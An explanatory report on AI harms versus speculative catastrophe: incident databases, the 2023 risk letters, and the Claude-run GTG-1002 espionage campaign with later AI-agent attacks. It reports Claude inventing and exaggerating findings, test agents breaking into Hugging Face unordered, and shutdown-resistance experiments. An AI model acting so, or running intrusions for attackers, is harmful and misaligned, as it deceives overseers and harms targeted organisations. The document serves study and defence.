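# Documented AI harms and speculative catastrophe: cyberattacks, military drones and the dispute over where safety attention should go

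## The terms of the debate and how it began

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have already helped people break into computer networks, steer attack drones and choose bombing targets. Many researchers also warn of disasters that have not happened, including human extinction. People who work on one kind of danger often suspect that those who work on the other are taking funding and government attention away from them, and the two groups have argued about this since at least 2016. The argument became a public quarrel in the spring of 2023, after two widely signed statements about the dangers of future AI.

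### What the words mean

A *documented harm* is damage to people, property or institutions that has occurred, with evidence that an AI system contributed to it. A *speculative risk* is a possible harm of a kind that has not yet occurred, so people can only estimate its likelihood through argument or forecasting. "Speculative" describes the state of the evidence and is not meant to be dismissive. For example, a nuclear war between two nuclear powers is speculative in this sense, but few people consider it far-fetched.

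*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on a very large scale, though each study sets its own threshold for "very large". *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not want. A system has a *human in the loop* if a person must approve each action, such as a strike, before it happens. A supervisor who can only watch and stop the system does not qualify.

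*Loss of control* is harder to define. It means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but specialists disagree about how bad things must get before the term applies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, keep the term for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition because it excludes everything short of catastrophe. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, ranging from a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world. It sets out a scale from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, which runs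 from "deviation" (harm without national consequences) through "bounded" loss of control (severe damage that people can contain with difficulty) to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible.

Whether loss of control has happened yet depends on the definition. It plainly has on the graded scale, but it is still a speculative risk on the narrow definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the recent experiments, such as those on self-replication and resistance to shutdown, as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

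### Four questions inside one distinction

Writers usually sort AI harms into "near-term" and "long-term", or "real" and "speculative". Each pair conflates four separate questions: when a harm occurs, how certain it is, how large it is, and whether anyone intended it.

Suppose a hostile government uses an AI agent to find weaknesses in a power company's network and blacks out a region in midwinter. Attackers could attempt this with today's systems, so the risk is near in time. The harm would be deliberate and could be enormous, since heating, hospitals and water pumps all run on electricity. Yet nobody has documented such an attack. The blackout therefore fits neither category if "near-term" means "already happening" and "speculative" means "far off".

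Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, describe a society that slowly loses control over its water and electricity because both have come to rely on AI. The damage could be very great even without an attacker or a single day on which control was lost.

| Case | When | How sure | How large | Does a person intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch tax office wrongly accuses families of fraud on the basis of AI risk profiles | Past | Documented | Tens of thousands of families | No |
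| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Possible now | No case yet | A region or a country | Yes |
| Utilities come to depend on AI that nobody can fully control | Somewhat later | No case yet | A country or more | No |
| Misaligned AI causes human extinction | Disputed | Argued and forecast | Everyone | No |

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) was an early attempt to break the distinction into parts. It identified four dimensions in how researchers used the two labels: capabilities (today's systems or far more advanced ones), impacts (immediate or distant), certainty and extremity. All four are matters of degree. The first two both concern time, but separating them can be useful because a system already in use may have consequences that last for generations, for instance by entrenching an inequality. Intent is not among the four dimensions, but it is part of the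 classification that Bengio and colleagues use, which separates malicious use from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Intent matters for the remedy, since catching criminals and building more reliable systems are different jobs. Intent can also vary within a topic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recognises that loss of control, for example, could result from people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system.

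Confusing the dimensions has led people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe one such exchange. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014 that a superhuman AI could threaten human existence, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such a machine soon. Two defenders of Bostrom replied that his argument had never depended on its coming soon. Etzioni had addressed timing, but the disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

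Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the deepest source of the divide is a tension between certainty and extremity. The worst outcomes mostly have the least evidence behind them, so researchers have to decide whether evidence or severity matters more. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Funders who did prioritize risks from advanced AI reasoned that they should care most about whatever would affect the most people most deeply. Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

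### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols. The letter raised near-term concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as the possibility that nonhuman minds might replace humanity, and the policies it proposed included liability for harm and watermarks for synthetic media. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's.

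Some of the loudest objections came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote listed "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the costs and biases of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring "active harms" was a privilege some people did not have. On 31 March she and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major replied through DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, attributes the harms of AI to the acts of people and companies that deploy automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the reply at greater length, including the harms the four had in mind: exploitation of workers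 and mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West made the argument now known as the distraction hypothesis, that attention to existential risk from AI takes attention away from present harms.

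Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another critic whose work the letter cited, had argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make such threats worse. Her concern does not fit a split between present harms and future catastrophe, because she was worried about existential risk from existing systems. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered the critics by saying that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

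The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority" and proposes no policy. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement does not mention present harms, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day, calls it crucial to address the damage that AI is already doing. Far more people read the statement than the press release, and the replies were to the statement.

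Those replies, which Sætra and Danaher collected, made at least two different complaints. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wanted time and attention to go to privacy, bias and environmental effects because these were actually happening, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl added that research money and attention are limited. Evidence could in principle settle this claim about scarcity. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and policy, questioned motives. She called existential risk a "fantasy" and the statement an attempt to interfere with regulation, especially the European Union's AI Act. An opinion article in Scientific American also contrasted the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity" with wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

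Sætra and Danaher thought the quarrel would look odd to a corporate risk manager, who routinely handles likely small losses and unlikely ruinous ones together. They placed AI risks on a grid of likelihood against impact, rating runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias as almost the reverse. They offered these placements only as illustrations. They also recognised that the grid does little to answer objections like Bryson's, because critics who see the talk of extinction as a political manoeuvre are unlikely to use it.

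Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who had signed the statement and helped to draft it and gather signatures, gave a fuller reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have the same two causes. The first is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. They gave the example of a health system that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in for it, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. The second is competition combined with weak accountability, which rewards companies and public bodies for deploying systems before they have checked them. The Dutch tax office had replaced human judgment with AI in the name of efficiency, and its false accusations pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

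If the two problems share causes, they should also share some remedies. Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, meaningful human control over critical decisions, and a shift of funding from making AI smarter to making it safer. In their view, an auditor who looks for bias in facial recognition could also look for signs that a system is evading human control. They conceded that work on the two problems sometimes differs, but did not say how to divide money between them when it does.

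### The positions today

The labels are still in use after the letters, though Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, warn that there are more than two camps and that people within each disagree. Those who put present harms first include Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) in response to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had warned that humanity might not be here in five years. The best-known case for putting catastrophe first comes from longtermists, philosophers such as Bostrom and Toby Ord who treat the long-run future as a key moral priority. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises it, extinction would prevent all future generations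 from being born, and many longtermists regard AI as its leading possible cause this century. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a related position, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Brauner and Chan hold that both problems need work at once. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) offers a more modest version, in which the two research communities cooperate on the problems they share, because it doubts that they can or should merge.

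AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, has published a careful case for putting present harms first. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities like those of people, the sole focus of policy, though they do not dismiss long-term risks. They argue that officials who assume that AGI is inevitable stop asking what kinds of AI a society wants and ask only how to make AGI safe.

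Loi and colleagues mainly object to the use of expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. A 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives then counts as a loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so no present injustice could ever take priority. They reply that the 1% is the personal judgment of whichever experts someone polled and can't be checked by repeated trials, as the odds of a coin toss can. They also argue that dignity and basic rights cannot be quantified for such a calculation. They suspect that the method neglects slower routes to disaster, in which rights violations weaken democracies until states can no longer cooperate against any large threat, although they grant that this needs empirical study. Their own programme is to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights, test chatbots' election safeguards, and investigate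 data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI.

They accept that this work and long-term safety research could inform each other, but not while one side uses a method in which extinction always outweighs everything else. The objection is strongest against arguments that depend on counting people not yet born. It is weaker against people who think the danger is both likely and close, since they can make their case by counting only those already alive.

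## What incident databases record

Counts of harm from AI usually come from two public databases. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies on human editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news from around the world. Both draw mainly on press reports, but their rules differ, so an event that counts as an incident in one can be excluded from the other.

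### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, typically a news article, a court filing or a company's notice. Editors then apply the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which defines an *incident* as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. They judge the system's importance by whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause, and the editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true.

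An event counts as a *near harm* only if an outside intervention prevented the harm. A bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice counts, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually doesn't, because the safeguard worked. The editors file hazards that have not yet led to any event as *issues*, and they normally leave out forecasts and thought experiments.

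Each incident gets one number, no matter how many reports describe it, and a later lawsuit or recall goes under the existing entry. For example, the espionage campaign that hackers ran with Anthropic's model Claude in 2025 is a single incident with 34 reports. The editors can also mark an event as a *variant* of an earlier one if the system, causes and harms are much the same, which can keep one faulty facial-recognition system from producing many separate incidents.

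The OECD's monitor turns news articles into database entries without an editor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the resulting events each day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model then classifies the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. A third model writes the title and summary from three articles and checks the ten most similar existing entries for duplicates. The system collects articles for four days after an event. Later coverage is likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story can count more than once.

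The OECD defines an *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, which is a much looser test than nearly causing one. On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as a hazard a series of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could cause human extinction. The monitor's total therefore mixes documented harms with warnings about speculative ones.

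### The counts and their trend

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Additions have sped up since. The quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2025), one of the database's editors, covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The February 2026 roundup covers 108, the May roundup 109 and the August roundup 148. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828, an increase of 210 in about three and a half months.

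These numbers are based on the date an editor added each incident, not the date of the harm, so the batch for May to July 2026 includes an arrest from 2021. Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that totals for past years also change as editors work through older reporting.

The OECD's figures are far larger. Its monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026 and about 19,565 on 2 December, a rise of nearly 29 a day. Stanford HAI reported that monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026.

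Some of the growth comes from journalists paying more attention, as Atherton acknowledges in Booth (2026), *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article in TIME. The OECD also notes on its site that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if coverage of AI products and companies grew faster than coverage of harm, so the decline does not show that AI has become safer. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of harm without a good count of how often people use these systems in the settings where harm occurs, and no such count exists.

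### Scams, sexual images, leaks and chatbots

Cyberattacks and military uses of AI make up a small part of the recorded incidents. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton grouped by theme for May to July 2026, 27 were scams and impersonation, 25 were political influence operations, 19 were errors in court filings, policy papers and other formal records, and 18 involved robots and self-driving vehicles. The group for AI agents and cyberattacks had 11 incidents. Another group had eight, and it combined military targeting with facial recognition, automated moderation and access to benefits.

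Taipei prosecutors indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026 over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning software to take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims. The AI Incident Database records the scam as one incident. In many frauds, nobody learns which tool the criminals used, and Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

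Sexual deepfakes became widespread in the last days of 2025, when an update to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, let users sexualise photographs of real women and minors. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the feature. New Mexico's justice department has since sued xAI, alleging that Grok generated abuse images of real children in the state and that the company ignored repeated warnings.

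Whether a privacy breach counts as an AI incident depends on how the incident database defines the term. In August 2026 the OECD monitor listed a face-search service called ClarityCheck, which had left more than 9 million facial images in an unsecured database. The images were there because of an AI product, but a configuration error caused the leak. The AI Incident Database would probably exclude it, because the guide by Atherton and McGregor rules out data that escape through ordinary access controls when no AI component caused the exposure.

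Harm involving chatbots is a newer category. The May to July batch includes a group of 11 incidents involving chatbots and the risk of violence or self-harm. In some, a chatbot allegedly reinforced a user's delusions, exposed a child to sexual or violent material, or failed someone at risk of suicide. In at least four, people reportedly consulted ChatGPT in connection with a killing or an attack on others. Discrimination is an older category. In the same batch, police in Maryland and Florida reportedly arrested two people after facial recognition misidentified them. According to Booth, reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Those trends are based on a language model's classification of the incidents, which its developers had not yet fully validated.

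### Imagined risks and recorded harms

Comparing experts' worries with recorded incidents might show whether they worry about the wrong things. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using three groups of data. To learn what developers worry about, the team downloaded 461,181 model cards, the pages that describe models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The team used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract the separate risks, then reviewed them.

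The team used the MIT Risk Repository, a list of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, to represent researchers' worries. They used the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025 to represent recorded harms. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. It classified each item three times, and the team kept a category if it came up at least twice. In a test on risks that people had already labelled, the method chose the same category 83% of the time.

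Of the seven categories, discrimination and toxicity accounts for 27% of recorded harms and system safety for 24%. Developers mention both more often, at 44% and 37%.

| Category | Risks developers mention | Risks researchers list | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, disinformation campaigns and other malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
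| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Almost all incidents in the "system safety" category are ordinary failures rather than loss of control. In one incident, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. AI systems pursuing their own goals account for less than 1% of recorded harms, but that figure is from January 2025, before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

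Rao and colleagues regard malicious use and misinformation as researchers' blind spots. They are less critical of how researchers treat socioeconomic and environmental harms, which make up 18% of the risks researchers imagine but only 4% of recorded harms. They think researchers are looking ahead here, because systemic harms take longer to appear and rarely make the news. This may well be right, but the data would look the same if researchers had exaggerated these harms.

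The percentages are also a poor measure of concern. An author who wants a complete list of risks may give fraud and inequality one line each, whatever their relative importance. For developers, the team counted all 37,401 mentions, including copies, so the warnings on a widely copied model card count far more than those on a card written from scratch.

### What the records miss

News coverage first limits which incidents the database records. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. An editor's interests can also affect what it includes. Atherton became interested in manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 political influence operations in the May to July batch concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million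 people. Other small countries may have had as many that nobody searched for.

War and espionage are even harder to document, because the people who know most have reasons to keep quiet. The public learned of the Claude espionage campaign because Anthropic announced it. One of the 34 reports in the database, *Anthropic Warns Cyberattack Barriers Have Fallen as AI Capabilities Accelerate* (2025), is a cryptocurrency news site's summary of that announcement, so the 34 reports are not all independent sources. The European Union and California now require AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical ones meet the threshold.

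Slow harms are often not recorded as incidents. If a study finds that a pricing or hiring algorithm disadvantages one group by a few per cent across millions of decisions, but doesn't identify particular events, then under the guide, editors should file it as an issue. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT who works on incident data, told Booth that erosion of rights and loss of privacy are less obvious in single incidents but "add up to quite significant harms overall". The OECD monitor records some gradual change, but only when it appears in a news story. In November 2026 the OECD listed 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, and a German official's forecast of 800,000 lost jobs as a hazard.

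Machine-written entries add errors of their own. The OECD states that it does not verify the articles it uses, and the summaries can make the articles' claims sound more certain than they are. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* describes the deaths of Russian soldiers in a secret trial as the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, although the story rests on one man's account. Another OECD entry classifies a report of job losses as an incident, although it describes the information as "unverified and anonymous". Entries can also be internally inconsistent. The summary of a police warning in Hyderabad describes hackers using AI agents to commit "significant financial fraud", but the explanation below it classifies the event as a hazard because no harm has yet occurred.

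### Why the counts cannot rank harms by size

Each incident counts once, regardless of its severity. An early entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear, after 11 rows of men, was a Barbie doll. It adds as much to the total as the Taiwanese scam with its 20,000 alleged victims. A category may therefore have many entries because its harms are frequent and easy to report, while the worst events may be in categories with few entries.

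Weighting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on how severe they are. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, which statisticians conventionally call "fair", on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched the reviewers' final, agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, though that is a low standard. Ten incidents are too few to settle how reliable such ratings can be, but the result is a reason to distrust any ranking of harms that depends on small differences in severity.

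The counts are better evidence that a kind of harm exists and keeps recurring. The fraud entries, for example, show that AI-assisted impersonation is already happening. The counts also give a rough minimum for how often such harms occur, rough because some of the allegations may be false. Extinction and other harms that have not occurred are absent from the totals, but their absence does not indicate how likely they are. Comparing those risks with present harms requires other evidence, such as expert forecasts, which have their own weaknesses.

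## The espionage campaign run with Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude as an AI agent to break into the networks of companies and governments. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts and warned targets. Anthropic published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers, whom the company calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It did not name the victims or estimate their losses, so the report is more useful for understanding how such an attack works than for judging how much damage this one did.

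Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but published no evidence for this. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) uses the more cautious phrase "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

### What Claude did and what people decided

The hackers built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software. The system divided the work among several copies of Claude and saved their results, so an operation could resume after a break without anyone reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic describes six stages of the campaign.

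| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations to attack |
| Surveying the target | Mapped networks and listed the services running on them, for several targets at once | Almost none |
| Finding a way in | Searched for weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen logins and entry to the most sensitive systems |
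| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented every step | None |

Anthropic reports that a break-in typically took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. Stealing a database typically took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The evidence suggests that the hackers later passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

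The campaign had no human in the loop in the strict sense, because people approved the start of a stage and not each action within it. But people chose the victims and decided what to steal, which makes the campaign a clear case of misuse. By contrast, nobody ordered OpenAI's test agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What the figure of 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of the attack, and that people did the rest. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic called this speed "simply impossible to match" for human hackers (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

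That pace is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but weaker evidence that the model was exercising judgment, since an ordinary scanning program also sends many requests a second. As further evidence that Claude was doing analysis, Anthropic cites the fact that it took in far more data than it wrote out. This fits sorting through stolen files better than answering an operator's questions.

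Anthropic published no formula for the estimate. If it measures time, the human share in the two examples above was roughly 1% to 14%, so people must have spent more time on other work, perhaps setting up each operation. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the labour of building the system.

Any measure of effort also treats useful and useless work alike. An hour that Claude spent on a dead end counts for more than the minute someone took to decide to attack a government ministry. The figure doesn't mean that the hackers would have achieved only a tenth or a fifth as much without AI. They might have used other software, hired more people or attacked fewer targets.

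### Overstated and invented findings

Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The hackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company did not publish an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the labour Claude saved was lost to checking.

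The errors also affected how much control the human approvals provided. Operators spent a few minutes reading Claude's findings and recommendations before deciding whether to proceed. If a summary was wrong, the operator's decision could easily be wrong too.

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others, since a program can test whether a login works more easily than whether a stolen document matters to an intelligence service. Attackers have since automated the easier checks. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a criminal whose system retested the agents' findings before adding them to a report, and a group in China whose agents tested their attack code on laboratory copies of the target product. Invented findings are therefore a less dependable obstacle than they seemed in 2025, at least for technical work that a computer can check.

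### Doubts about the evidence and the novelty

Security specialists were divided over the 2025 report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained in CyberScoop that it contained no *indicators of compromise*, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders already had ways to detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The US senator Chris Murphy took the report as a warning, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies seeking rules that favour them.

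LeCun questions Anthropic's motive, and Anthropic does have an interest in how governments regulate AI, but that interest doesn't settle whether the attack happened as described. Beaumont's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Without indicators, outsiders could not look for the same intruders elsewhere, and only Anthropic had the records of what Claude did. The 2026 report includes indicators for several groups, which partly answers the complaint for those cases but not for GTG-1002.

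Beaumont and Anthropic mostly agree about the tools. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 report that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software and wrote code mainly to connect it. The company considers it new that a model coordinated the tools with little supervision. This may make little difference to the defenders of a single network, because the tools leave familiar traces. It matters more for the number of networks a small team can attack at once.

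Even the claim to be first depends on how much autonomy is required. Earlier in 2025 a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims. Anthropic wrote that Claude was allowed to make "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Yet in November, to contrast its earlier findings with GTG-1002, the company described people as "very much" in the loop in those findings. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile completely. The two cases may have differed more in scale and the importance of their targets than in how much the model decided.

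Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrate everyone else. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asks why the models give attackers what they want "90% of the time". He seems to read Anthropic's figure as a success rate, but it is the share of the work that Claude did. The attackers broke into a handful of about 30 targets, and Claude produced some false findings, which is closer to the patchy performance Tentler would expect.

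In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray thought that even if the sceptics were right that AI-enabled hacking was weak at the time, defenders would be foolish to assume it would stay that way. The cases from the following year support his view.

### What had changed by September 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that by then GTG-1002's methods had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state spies to individuals acting alone, and that anyone could download free software that reproduced much of them. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, which is roughly how GTG-1002 had divided the work.

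In the most serious espionage case, a Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in drones. Anthropic connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers linked to the Russian state. The attackers stole the complete development software for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

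Criminals worked in much the same way. Anthropic suspects that several were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of these suspected affiliates broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same attacker also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies, about as many targets as GTG-1002 had, in about four days. That attacker hoped to get access to an unreleased Claude model but never did.

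A French-speaking activist, working alone, took about 140,000 records from a political campaigning platform, including people's political opinions. The activist ran the operation for a month using AI access keys stolen from other customers. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the key's owner is billed for the computing and the attack looks like the owner's activity.

These examples do not show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, and it can see only what people do with Claude. Anthropic also examined a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though this sample excludes anyone it did not catch. It concluded that the ability to orchestrate AI now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. But the most common use was making attack tools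 such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts had done, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Other companies have reported related activity. In July 2026 Microsoft described one of the Russian-speaking group's methods, which involved compromised hotel wifi. Microsoft's account is outside evidence that the method was in use, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. In September Google published a case in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a large theft of login details in under six hours. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook summarises the Google case in 이 (2026), *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a Korean article whose title is a question about whether the attackers in a still larger theft had used AI.

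### The Binance theft

That larger theft was from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, possibly the largest financial theft in history. The role of AI in that theft is disputed, whereas GTG-1002 relied heavily on AI but did an unknown amount of damage.

Binance published its account five days later, and The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In June an employee who worked on Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance found out, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September a second engineer interviewed with a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer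 and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.

Nine days later the attackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the assets and promised to repay its customers. The company told EconoTimes that it had replenished 98% of the affected holdings by 31 October (*Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

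Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that AI was largely incidental to the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements: tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he says. To Segal, the new part is that the hackers used the victim's own AI against it.

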